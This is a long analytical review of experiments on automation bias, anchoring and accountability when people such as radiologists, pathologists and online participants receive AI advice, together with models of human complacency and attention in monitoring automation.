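Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested how the timing of AI advice affected 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. The radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present in each. An AI gave every finding a confidence score and put a red triangle beside those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then clicked a button to reveal the output and could revise their answers.

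Radiologists who saw the AI's output straight away marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65% for those who answered first. With only 19 people, this is weak evidence. If order made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the predicted direction about 7% of the time. According to Fogliato and colleagues, earlier experiments with lay people gave mixed results. One found that answering first slightly improved predictions, and another found no sign of anchoring.

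The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, including about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. In 47 of the revisions, they added a finding that the AI had flagged. Since the AI flagged about 11% of all findings, these additions raised the share of flagged findings they marked from roughly 61% to 65%. If the group that saw the AI's output first would also have marked 61% without help, seeing the output first raised the share by about ten percentage points, and seeing it second raised it by about four.

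They probably should have revised more. The AI was right on 94% of findings and these radiologists on 90%, and they disagreed on 11%. Those figures imply that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. (The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had marked it.)

The radiologists' anchoring on their own answers could explain this, but so could the effort of reopening a finished diagnosis. They often spent little time on the AI's output. Fogliato and colleagues compare the second step to recovering from an interruption. They also cite research in which people regretted decisions more when they had reversed them, even if the reversal had improved the result.

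The red triangles allow a more precise comparison, because a finding that scored 61% had one and a finding that scored 59% didn't, though the two were almost equally likely to be present. Radiologists who saw the AI's output first marked 20% of findings that scored 55% to 59% and 48% of those that scored 60% to 65%, compared with 25% and 40% for those who gave their own answers first. Anchoring on the score can't explain why the jump was larger in the first group, because the scores on either side of the cut-off were so similar. The radiologists may have anchored on the AI's yes-or-no answer, or the triangle may have drawn their attention to a finding they would otherwise have skipped in a list of 33. The attention explanation also predicts an effect of order, because a triangle can't guide a search that is already over.

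Order made little difference for findings that needed urgent care. Radiologists marked 67% of these when they saw the AI's flag first and 65% when they saw it second. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the main results. They suggest that the radiologists worked harder on the urgent findings. If so, order mattered mainly where people made less effort, which fits the effort explanation at least as well as anchoring.

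On the findings that radiologists were least likely to dispute, those who answered before seeing the AI's advice were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) but less often when it was right (94% compared with 96%).

### Planted errors in mammograms

A more recent experiment, *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (Filippo Pesapane and colleagues, *European Radiology*, 2026), found almost no effect of order, according to AuntMinnieEurope. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. The radiologists saw the recommendation before deciding in some cases and after a first reading in others.

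| | Wrong advice shown first | Wrong advice shown second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the researchers counted | Following the wrong advice | Changing a correct first answer towards the wrong advice |
| All readers | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) |
| Least experienced readers | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Most experienced readers | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| All readers, with heatmaps of the areas that influenced the AI | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

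The researchers call the first error automation bias and the second anchoring-related revision bias. These names are confusing, because anchoring on the AI's answer should be strongest when readers see it before making their own judgement. Readers who answer first and then switch to the AI's category have moved away from their own initial answer, which looks more like deference than anchoring.

The two rates also measure different things. When the advice came first, readers counted as following it even if they would have chosen the same wrong category without help. When the advice came second, such readers didn't count, because they had no correct first answer to change. The denominator of 180 still seems to include these cases, since 60 altered recommendations and six readers make 360 readings, or 180 for each order.

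The two conditions would be comparable if both were measured by how often the final answer matched the wrong advice. If readers had already chosen the AI's wrong category and kept it in nine of the 180 cases where the advice came second, the final answer would match the wrong advice in 70 cases, compared with 65 when the advice came first. The small difference in the published rates could therefore become a small difference in the opposite direction on this measure.

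Even if all the readings were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between 36.1% and 33.9% would run from about −8 to 12 percentage points, which includes the six-point gap that Fogliato and colleagues found. The true uncertainty is greater because there were only six readers. The readers had also read every mammogram without the AI at least a month earlier, so some may have remembered their own opinion even when the advice came "first".

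Pesapane's radiologists abandoned a correct answer in a third of cases, while the veterinary radiologists changed only about 5% of the answers on which they disagreed with the AI. Pesapane's radiologists may have revised more readily because changing one category takes less work than going back through 33 findings. A recommendation only one category away may also seem like a reasonable second opinion on a borderline case.

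Heatmaps roughly halved both rates, but the session with heatmaps came last, so practice or growing wariness could have contributed.

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's output. He calls this "the cheapest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer". His own experiment gives little support for the advice, but it is too small to show the advice is wrong.

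### Two measures of the same movement

In their pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues reported automation bias and anchoring separately, but they didn't vary the order. All the experts estimated tumour cell percentages alone first and with the AI's prediction later. Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists, two were residents and one was another member of pathology staff. Fifteen had more than 15 years' experience. The AI was a working model that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

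To measure automation bias, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a common form of DNA sequencing. They counted a case as automation bias when the expert's first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold, but the AI's prediction and the expert's second estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In another 29, correct advice moved a wrong estimate to the correct side.

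The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert's first estimate was already wrong, so it isn't comparable with the rates of about a third in the mammography experiment.

Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring by fitting a model that predicts an expert's second estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction. The first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44.

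The wrong answers in 7% of the assessments and the general shift toward the AI's estimates are two measures of the same movement. Suppose the true figure and an expert's first estimate are both 30%, and the AI says 15%. If the expert moves halfway, to 22.5%, the answer crosses the threshold and counts as automation bias. If the true figure and the first estimate are both 40% and the AI still says 15%, moving halfway gives 27.5%. The expert has moved further, by 12.5 points instead of 7.5, but the answer doesn't count as automation bias. The experiment therefore doesn't show that different mechanisms caused the wrong answers and the general shift.

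For some analyses, the researchers used a reliance score that always lies between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The score counts any change in an expert's estimate as reliance on the AI, even a change away from the AI's estimate. Suppose the AI's estimate is 50% and an expert's first estimate is 40%. The expert ignores the AI, but the second estimate differs from the first because repeated estimates vary. If the second estimate is 45%, the score is 5 / (5 + 5) = 0.5. If it is 35%, the score is 5 / (15 + 5) = 0.25. The average of the two scores is 0.375, although the AI had no influence. The experts' average of 0.51 may therefore overstate how much they relied on the AI. A second round without the AI would have shown how much their estimates vary anyway, and how often they cross the 25% threshold by chance.

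With the countdown, the weight on the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Automation bias occurred in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. The average error in those cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, though 19 cases are too few to measure this precisely.

Relying more on the AI under time pressure may have been sensible, because the countdown made the experts' own estimates worse. The countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they worked alone, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 when they had the AI.

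The experts also seem to have distinguished good advice from bad. They gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues emphasise that the experts still moved towards the worse advice, but someone who simply anchored on the AI's number would have no reason to move less when it was wrong. The gap between the two weights probably overstates how well the experts told good advice from bad, because an expert whose first estimate was far off by chance would tend to come closer to the truth, and so to good advice, on a second attempt.

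### Time to move away from an anchor

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that anchoring occurs because people start from a value and adjust it, but stop too soon. If so, more time should let them adjust further. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022) tested this idea with advice from an AI.

In the first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class from ten facts, such as hours of study and past failures. After 15 practice questions, they answered 36 more with the AI's prediction on the screen. The researchers had reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions. Each question lasted 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, and workers couldn't move on early. They rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Disagreement with the other predictions stayed at around 10%, so extra time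 didn't simply make workers disagree with the AI more often in general.

Extra time also lets people read more of the facts, so the attention explanation would also predict an improvement. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a group that answered without the AI at each time limit. If that group had also improved by 19 points between 10 and 25 seconds, adjustment away from an anchor would not be needed to explain the improvement.

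Rastogi and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 479 people, and the benefit of time largely disappeared. On questions where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people with 25 seconds were right 37.5% of the time, compared with 36.4% for people with about 18 seconds. At the first experiment's rate of about one percentage point per second, the difference would have been about seven points. The AI's errors in the larger experiment were natural ones rather than reversed predictions, so they may have been harder to catch.

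The AI had a much larger effect than time. People who had 25 seconds and no AI got 61.8% of the same questions right. When people with the AI had 25 seconds and also saw that its confidence was low, their accuracy rose from 37.5% to 43.8%. They may have used the extra time better or discounted advice they now knew was doubtful.

### How a rational person would respond

A person who changes their answer towards good advice is behaving rationally, so the change alone isn't evidence of anchoring. Rastogi and colleagues told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, and chose practice questions on which it had the same accuracy. In the main task of the first experiment, only 58.3% of the predictions it displayed were right. Participants who believed the stated figure had good reason to follow many of the wrong predictions.

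Varying the AI's stated accuracy would separate anchoring from rational use of advice. Suppose a participant thinks a student has a 30% chance of failing, or odds of 3 to 7, and the AI predicts failure. If the AI is right for 85% of students who pass and 85% of those who fail, and its mistakes are independent of the participant's, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7. The probability of failure rises to 71%, so the participant should switch to "fail".

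Rastogi and colleagues represent anchoring by raising the strength of the AI's evidence to a power, β. A person with β = 1 gives the advice the right weight, and a person with β above 1 gives it too much. The table compares both with someone who anchors in Tversky and Kahneman's original sense, moving 20 points towards whatever answer is on the screen.

| Stated accuracy of the AI | Correct use (β = 1) | Too much weight (β = 2) | Fixed pull of 20 points |
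| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 71% | 93% | 50% |
| 65% | 44% | 60% | 50% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| 35% | 19% | 11% | 50% |

When the AI is 85% accurate, a person who uses its advice correctly moves further than one who anchors. The last two rows are the informative ones. An AI that is right half the time on yes-or-no questions is no better than a coin flip, so people should stay at 30%. If it is right only 35% of the time, they should move away from its answer. A person who still moves towards it must be responding to something other than its stated accuracy.

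The table also shows that the β formula can't produce the wheel-of-fortune result, in which a number that people knew was random still shifted their estimates. Worthless evidence multiplies the odds by 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. The formula describes people who give evidence too much weight, and deference to the AI could equally cause that.

Real participants may not believe the stated accuracy, as in the experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, so they would first need to watch the AI answer practice questions.

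### The same number from a wheel, a person and an AI

An experiment could isolate anchoring by showing people the same number and changing only where they think it came from. Suppose four groups of pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells on a slide where the true figure is 40%. One group sees no number, and the other three see "60%". The experimenter tells one of these three groups that the number came from spinning a wheel, another that it is a colleague's estimate, and the third that it is an AI's. The experimenter also says that the colleague and the AI are equally accurate.

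The average answer might be 40% in the group shown no number, 43% in the group shown an irrelevant number, 47% in the group told that the number is an informed estimate, and 49% in the group told that the estimate came from a machine. Anchoring would then account for three points, treating the number as informed would add four, and believing that it came from a machine would add two. Those last two points could come from deference or from anything else that the label changes. If all three groups shown a number averaged 43%, anchoring alone would explain the shift.

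This subtraction assumes that the number anchors each group equally strongly. People may barely look at a number they know is random, which would make the three points an underestimate. They may also suspect that the experimenter chose the number as a hint, which would make the three points an overestimate. Spinning the wheel in front of the participants would reduce that suspicion.

Existing research covers parts of this design. Rastogi and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack in which irrelevant anchors influenced legal experts' sentencing decisions, so expertise doesn't prevent the effect. They also cite a 2018 study by Springer and colleagues in which people trusted an algorithm's random predictions after the researchers described it as accurate. Those participants believed the predictions were informative, so their trust is evidence about the effect of the description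 rather than about anchoring.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI than when it came from a person, with about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision. Anchoring on the first opinion would have the same effect whoever gave it, so it wouldn't by itself explain the difference. But the AI and the human readers didn't give identical opinions, and the AI's mistakes may have been easier to recognise.

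The four-group experiment could also test whether the starting point matters. Half of the pathologists in each group would give an initial answer before seeing the number, and the rest would examine the slide for just as long without answering. Both halves would have the same time to study the slide, so attention couldn't easily explain a difference between them. If the wheel's number shifted only those who hadn't yet answered, they would be using it as a starting point. If the AI's number shifted both halves equally, most of its influence would have to come from what people believe about the AI.

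## Making people answerable for the outcome

If people follow an aid because they can leave part of the job or the blame to it, they should make fewer errors when they know they must answer for the result, and more when they share the duty with other people or machines. The effort explanation also predicts fewer errors when people are accountable, while the authority explanation predicts no change.

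Adding people is a poor way to test the effect of sharing a duty, because an extra person is both someone else to rely on and someone who can catch errors. A second crew member made no significant difference in Skitka's simulator, but that result doesn't separate the two effects.

People may also have a good reason to check less when others share the duty. In the earlier example, where the aid was right 95% of the time and an error cost $100, a check saved $4.50 and cost $3. If a colleague will review the work afterwards and catch 90% of any remaining errors, the same check saves only $0.45, so it is sensible to skip it. (If the colleague skips the review for the same reason, nobody checks.) A fall in checking therefore doesn't prove that people feel less responsible. To show that, an experimenter would have to tell participants that the other reviewers rarely catch anything, and still find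 that participants checked less than people working alone.

### Accountability for accuracy, speed or tracking

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in a flight simulation in 2000, with 181 participants in five groups. One group had to answer for their overall performance, one for the accuracy of their decisions, one for their speed and one for how well they tracked a target. The fifth group didn't have to answer for anything. People who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy checked the automation more and made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for speed or tracking did not reduce errors.

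All four accountable groups expected to justify something, but people improved only when checking would help them meet the standard they had to answer for. If feeling answerable were enough to make people take over the whole job from the machine, all four groups should have improved. The result suggests that accountability directs effort toward what people must justify. Someone who must justify their tracking, for example, has good reason to watch the target and leave the gauges to the monitor.

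The responsibility explanation can fit this result if people divide responsibility by task, so that someone accountable for tracking still considers the gauges the monitor's job. But then it predicts the same pattern as the effort explanation. The authority explanation fits less well, because people who think the monitor is more reliable than their own judgment should follow it just as closely when they are accountable for accuracy. Its defenders would have to say that accountability made people look at the gauges, and that what they saw outweighed their belief in the monitor.

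Parasuraman and Manzey object that accountability may not have been necessary, because telling people that they will answer for their accuracy also gives them a specific goal, and the goal alone could produce the result. An experimenter could separate the two by giving everyone the goal of accuracy and telling only half that they will have to justify their performance. Suppose people with neither instruction follow 60% of false directives. If the goal alone lowers this to 42% and adding accountability lowers it to 40%, the goal accounts for 18 of the 20 percentage points.

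By contrast, when Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, it had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but this result came only from unplanned analyses. Pilots already answer for their flights at work, so an experimenter's instruction may add little. The link with felt accountability could arise because careful pilots both check more and feel more accountable.

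Another experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 undergraduates a simulated combat task, identifying enemies with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among participants whom the researchers had made accountable. This could mean that accountable participants stopped following the worse aid's mistakes, or that they ignored both aids. Either would remove the difference in errors between the aids, but only the first would make participants more accurate.

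### A reminder of responsibility or a warning about errors

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) compared a reminder of responsibility with a warning that the system makes mistakes. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, used a dashboard that rated job applicants. For each of two jobs, they chose the best five of ten applicants within ten minutes. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could find these errors only by opening the individual applicants' pages.

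Everyone read how the dashboard worked. One group also read that similar systems had made errors, so it was essential to verify the ratings. Another group read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

| | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
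| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 28 | 33 | 32 |
| Detailed applicant pages visited, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Chatbot interviews visited, second job | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning significantly increased both measures of checking in the table. The reminder did not, but it may still have had some effect. For the first job, the 95% confidence interval for the reminder's effect runs from 3.9 fewer pages to 8.2 more, which includes the warning's effect of 6.9. Comparing the two groups directly is more informative, because the researchers told both to verify the ratings but gave them different reasons. The published averages and standard deviations imply that the warning led to 4.7 more page visits than the reminder, with an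 interval from about −0.6 to 10. The warning probably worked better, but the experiment was too small to be sure.

It is also unclear how much the reminder changed people's sense of responsibility. To test this, Kupfer and colleagues asked participants whether they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under the data protection law. The reminder group agreed more (3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.64 for basic instructions), but only that group had read about the law, so a participant with basic instructions could have felt fully responsible and still disagreed.

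Neither instruction significantly improved the choices. The average score was above four out of five in every group, which left little room for improvement. For the second job, the significant increase in checking was in the chatbot interviews, which didn't contain the information that exposed the dashboard's errors. Participants who visited more of the detailed pages tended to choose better applicants (a correlation of 0.49 for the first job), so the warning might help with a harder task. But the correlation could also arise because more capable participants did both.

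Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the reminder failed because accountability improves performance when people answer for how they decide, but not when they answer for the outcome. That explanation fits this experiment poorly, because the reminder group expected questions about their reasoning. They also suggest, more plausibly, that people in an experiment already expect the researchers to evaluate them. The group with basic instructions may therefore have felt accountable too.

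### Feeling responsible and contributing to the outcome

A person can hold formal responsibility for a decision while contributing almost nothing to it. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, distinguish the duties that an organisation assigns to someone (role responsibility) from how much that person's actions shape the result (causal responsibility). They measure the second as

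causal responsibility = H(person's action, given the aid's output) / H(person's action)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula gives the share of uncertainty about a person's action that remains once we know the aid's recommendation. Suppose a factory inspector and an aid each classify half of all parts as faulty, and the inspector is equally likely to agree whichever answer the aid gives.

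| How often the inspector agrees with the aid | Inspector's causal responsibility |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1 |

The measure doesn't show whether the inspector checked anything. Someone who examines every part and finds that the aid is always right scores 0, the same as someone who copies the aid without looking. An inspector who flips a coin, ignoring both the part and the aid, scores 1.

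In two laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer gave participants a classification task and aids of varying quality. They calculated how much an ideal user would contribute in each condition, and compared this with what participants did and how much participants thought they had contributed. The calculated values correlated strongly with both. Participants departed from the ideal only when they were poor at the task and had a much better aid. In those cases, they relied on the aid too little and took on more responsibility than they should have.

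In *Judging one's own or another person's responsibility in interaction*, one member of each pair worked with an automated system while the other watched. The users' behaviour again matched the theoretical predictions.

These results complicate the responsibility explanation, in which people check less because they feel less responsible. If people's sense of responsibility follows their actual contribution, they could instead feel less responsible because they check less. The same could be true of Skitka's students who felt they had handed over responsibility.

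### Explanations that shift responsibility to the AI

The experiment in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. In it, 200 online participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The researchers had altered some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time. Of the participants, 102, chosen at random, also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. On average, participants abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one 1.0 times and corrected a wrong answer with the AI's help 0.6 times.

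After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome. The researchers then fitted a mediation model, which splits the relationship between two variables into paths through other variables. In their model, explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Greater transparency was directly linked to fewer switches to wrong answers, but it was also linked to more trust in the AI and to holding it more responsible, both of which were linked to more switches to wrong answers. The path from transparency to wrong switches had a strength of 0.22 through responsibility and 0.21 through trust.

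These figures describe the effect of the AI seeming transparent, which is much stronger than the effect of showing an explanation. The path from explanations to wrong switches through responsibility has three links. Multiplying them gives 0.192 × 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.042 standard deviations for each standard deviation of the explanation variable, or about 0.11 extra wrong switches per person over the 12 cars. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and giving the AI responsibility was only 0.10, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that explanations shift responsibility to the AI at all.

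Mediation analysis can test whether the data fit a proposed chain of causes. If people who gave the AI more responsibility had switched no more often than others, that would have counted against this chain. But the analysis can't establish the order of the links, because the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations. Participants who thought the AI was transparent might have differed in many other ways from those who didn't.

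The wording of the statements that participants rated makes reverse causation especially plausible. One was "I feel that this outcome is largely due to the AI's estimation", and another credited the AI with most of what the participant had accomplished. Neither was about who should take the blame. A participant who had adopted the AI's answer for four cars had more reason to agree with these statements than one who had never changed an answer. Matschak and colleagues compared their model with alternatives in which trust and responsibility affected each other, but not with one in which switching answers came first.

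They recommend telling users that the final decision remains theirs, but did not test this. Kupfer and colleagues tested a similar reminder and detected no benefit. Randomly giving this message to half of the participants in the car task would provide better evidence than another questionnaire, because switching couldn't affect who received the message.

### Accountability for checking an AI's work

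Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, varied accountability directly in six experiments with 1,370 participants in total. In the first, participants played employees of a marketing agency and accepted or rejected four social media posts written by an AI. Two posts contradicted the client's instructions, for example by saying a shop was open all day and night. The high-accountability group had to check the posts thoroughly, submit them to a manager and justify their decisions. The low-accountability group only had to do basic checks, and their posts could go straight to the client.

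These instructions change both how much checking the job requires and whether anyone will ask about it. A participant in the low-accountability group who did only a quick check was following instructions. The manager's review also works against the intended effect, since people may check less carefully when they expect someone else to catch their mistakes.

Le and Kunz report that people who felt less accountable were more likely to neglect checking, and that failing to check predicted accepting wrong posts. But their analysis uses how accountable people said they felt instead of the group the researchers assigned them to. It therefore loses the main advantage of a randomised experiment, because careless people may say they feel less accountable whatever their instructions.

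The effect on decisions also seems modest. In a later experiment with a promotional email that misstated the terms of a car deal, the two groups differed by 2.76 points in how accountable they felt. According to the model, a difference of that size would raise the chance of accepting the email from 50% to about 57% by making people check less. In this experiment and the two before it, felt accountability had no significant effect on accepting wrong output other than through checking.

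Other experiments in the series tested when accountability matters most. Low accountability was most strongly linked to neglected checking when the scenario described both a complicated task and several urgent jobs. This fits the effort explanation better than a strict shortage of attention, because people with no attention to spare couldn't check more, however accountable they felt. However, participants only read about the urgent jobs and didn't have to divide their attention between real ones.

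In an imagined scheduling job, people who tended to neglect checking were especially unwilling to oversee the AI when their job depended on colleagues' work. The responsibility explanation predicts this, but the study measured people's willingness to check, not whether they actually checked.

In the last experiment, failing to check was less strongly linked to a tendency to make commission errors when people were accountable for outcomes than when they were accountable for following a process. Kupfer and colleagues had suggested the opposite, that accountability for the process helps. The conflict may come from how participants understood "process". Having to explain how they weighed the evidence gives people a reason to examine it, while having to show that they completed every step may encourage them only to go through the steps.

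### Changing only who takes the blame

Wilkins writes in a thesis on accountability that researchers have mostly studied accountability between people and have paid surprisingly little attention to it in work with automation. None of the experiments above changes who is blamed while keeping the goal, instructions and rewards the same.

An experimenter could make people answerable for the outcome by having each participant inspect parcels for a stranger. Each error would cost the stranger $2 and the participant $1 of their own pay. All participants would see the same scans and the same AI advice. After an error, the experimenter would tell some strangers that the participant was responsible and others that the company that made the AI was responsible. Participants would know beforehand which message their stranger would get.

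Even this design doesn't fully separate responsibility from effort, because blame is unpleasant and so gives participants another reason to avoid errors. Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a check catches 90% of its errors, and a participant would give up 12 cents to avoid the trouble of checking. If an uncaught error loses the participant $1, a check is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × $1 = 9 cents, so the participant skips it. If avoiding blame for the error is worth another 50 cents, the check is worth 13.5 cents, and the same participant makes it. The effort explanation can therefore account for why people check more when they can be blamed, without giving responsibility any special role.

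The experimenter could test whether effort explains the effect of blame by showing half of each group a clear scan beside the AI's advice, so that checking took almost no work. If blame still reduced errors in that half, extra effort would be an unlikely explanation. Detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share of people who follow one piece of wrong advice would take about 290 people in each group.

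Another group could face blame only for errors they made by overruling the AI. If this group followed wrong advice more often than people blamed for every error, even with the clear scan in front of them, that would suggest that making people answerable can increase automation bias when they are punished more for mistakes made by overruling the AI than for mistakes made by following it.

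## Models that combine several mechanisms

Each of the five explanations fits only some of the results. Anchoring can't explain why people miss a fault that no aid reported, and a shortage of attention can't explain why people followed a computer more than a person when judging paintings but less when judging sarcasm. Researchers have therefore built models that combine several causes or extend one cause to more kinds of error.

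### An attention model with two feedback loops

Parasuraman and Manzey's model, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of where people direct their attention. It has four steps:

1. Features of the system, the person and the task create a tendency towards complacency. The system might be very reliable, for example, and the person might think well of technology.
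2. Workload and the person's current state, such as their motivation, determine whether this tendency takes effect.
3. If it does, the person withdraws attention from the automated task. They may check less, or look without taking anything in.
4. If the aid is right, no harm follows. If it fails, the person makes an omission or a commission error.

The outcome then feeds back into the first step. Someone who skips a check and suffers no harm has less reason to make the next one. If they notice a failure, they start checking again, but an unnoticed failure looks like a success. In Skitka's simulator, for example, a gauge that a student had missed returned to normal.

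Suppose an operator starts by checking 90% of an aid's advice, and each correct piece of advice lowers that rate by 2% of its current value. The operator always learns of a failure afterwards, which restores the rate to 90%. If every 20th piece of advice is wrong, the checking rate will have fallen to 61% by the time of each failure. If only every 50th is wrong, it will have fallen to 33%. Over 1,000 pieces of advice, the operator misses about 19 of 50 failures with the less reliable aid and 13 of 20 with the more reliable one. The operator therefore misses fewer failures in total with the more reliable aid, but is less likely to catch each one.

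The failure loop has better evidence than the success loop. Manzey and colleagues' students checked more after seeing the aid fail, but they made no more errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. An older experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray, described by Dzindolet and colleagues, fits the failure loop less well. People ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days, choosing manual or automatic control for each of three subsystems, one of which failed periodically. They rarely changed their choice within a session, even after a failure. But the model is about how closely people watch, and they may have watched the failing subsystem more closely without changing who controlled it.

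*The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance* is relevant to the second step. Participants in a simulated process-control task received instructions meant to make them more or less engaged and accountable, and so more or less attentive. When their diagnostic aid first failed, they became much worse at diagnosing and managing the fault, with few differences between the groups. If motivation decides whether a tendency to complacency takes effect, the attentive group should have coped better. However, the aid became unavailable rather than giving wrong advice. Anyone can notice a missing aid, so being attentive may have offered little advantage.

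Parasuraman and Manzey restrict their model to errors that involve attention, and they exclude people who lack the knowledge to check the aid. The model doesn't cover a pilot who reads the gauges correctly and believes the computer anyway, or a radiologist with five months' practice who can't tell that a suggested category is wrong. These exclusions mean that some awkward results don't count against the model, but also that it can't be a complete account of automation bias.

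### Three processes that can pull in opposite directions

Dzindolet and colleagues' framework combines three causes of reliance on an aid, none of them central. The first is a cognitive process, the mental shortcut. The second is a social process, in which people compare the aid's ability with their own, and it also includes a wish to feel in control. The third is the motivation to work hard. These causes can conflict. For example, the shortcut may tempt someone to rely on the aid, while overrating their own ability discourages it.

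This lets the framework explain both overreliance and disuse, which means relying on an aid too little. Dzindolet and colleagues support the framework by comparing two sets of experiments that used their photographs of camouflaged soldiers. In one set, students saw the aid's answer before giving their own. Their estimated chance of error was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, which the researchers interpret as more overreliance than disuse.

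In the other set, students answered before seeing the aid's answers, then chose whether their own answers or the aid's would determine a reward. Even among students who learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that answering first removed the shortcut, and that the social process then produced disuse. They also point out that either choice took equal effort, so the motivational process couldn't explain the disuse.

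Holding two processes fixed to study the third is a good plan, but this comparison doesn't quite do that, because the experiments differ in what they measure as well as in when students saw the aid's answer. One measures errors on individual photographs, and the other measures a single choice about a reward, which can also depend on whether taking credit for a machine's work seems fair. The photograph experiment also has no unaided baseline, so the higher error rate may only mean that the aid was wrong on harder photographs.

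The framework's predictions about stakes are less clear. Dzindolet and colleagues expect high penalties to reduce reliance on aids in their combat example. But they also predict that higher rewards or penalties would have increased reliance in their own experiments, where students used the aid too little. Either an increase or a decrease in reliance would therefore be consistent with their report. To make a firm prediction, they would have to specify when people put extra effort into doing the task themselves and when they put it into judging whether their own answer or the aid's is better.

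These models make a clearer prediction, that tired people will rely more on aids, but Parasuraman and Manzey report a finding in the opposite direction. This may be because tired people know they are tired and take more care. A model that accounts only for people's wish to save effort would leave this out.

### Models of monitoring

Farrell and Lewandowsky simulated the decline in operators' monitoring under automation in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000). Their connectionist model is a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. It reproduces the decline, the effects of varying the automation's reliability and the task's complexity, and the benefit of handing control back to the operator from time to time.

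One learning mechanism can therefore produce several results that otherwise seem to need separate explanations. But the researchers already knew these results when they built the model, and reproducing known results is an easier test than predicting a new one. A network that learns only from experience should barely respond to a warning. Consistent with this, Bahner and colleagues found that people who had experienced missed alarms did far better than people who had only heard about them. But Kupfer and colleagues found that a written warning nearly doubled the number of applicant pages people opened. To account for this, the network would need an additional input to represent what people have been told.

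Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes a model that predicts where people look. The chance of looking at a display depends on four things:

chance of looking = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how much a display stands out, and effort is how far the eyes have to move to reach it. Expectancy is how often something is likely to happen there, and value is the importance of the task it serves. Suppose, with invented scores, that a set of gauges gets 1 for salience, 3 for expectancy and 3 for value, minus 2 for effort, which totals 5, while a tracking target totals 8 and a fuel display 3. If people divide their looks in proportion to these totals, the gauges get 5 out of 16, or 31%. When software takes over the gauges, people expect fewer events that need their help, so expectancy might fall from 3 to 1, which would lower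 the gauges' share to 3 out of 14, or 21%. Moving the gauges beside the target would remove the effort and bring the share back to 31%.

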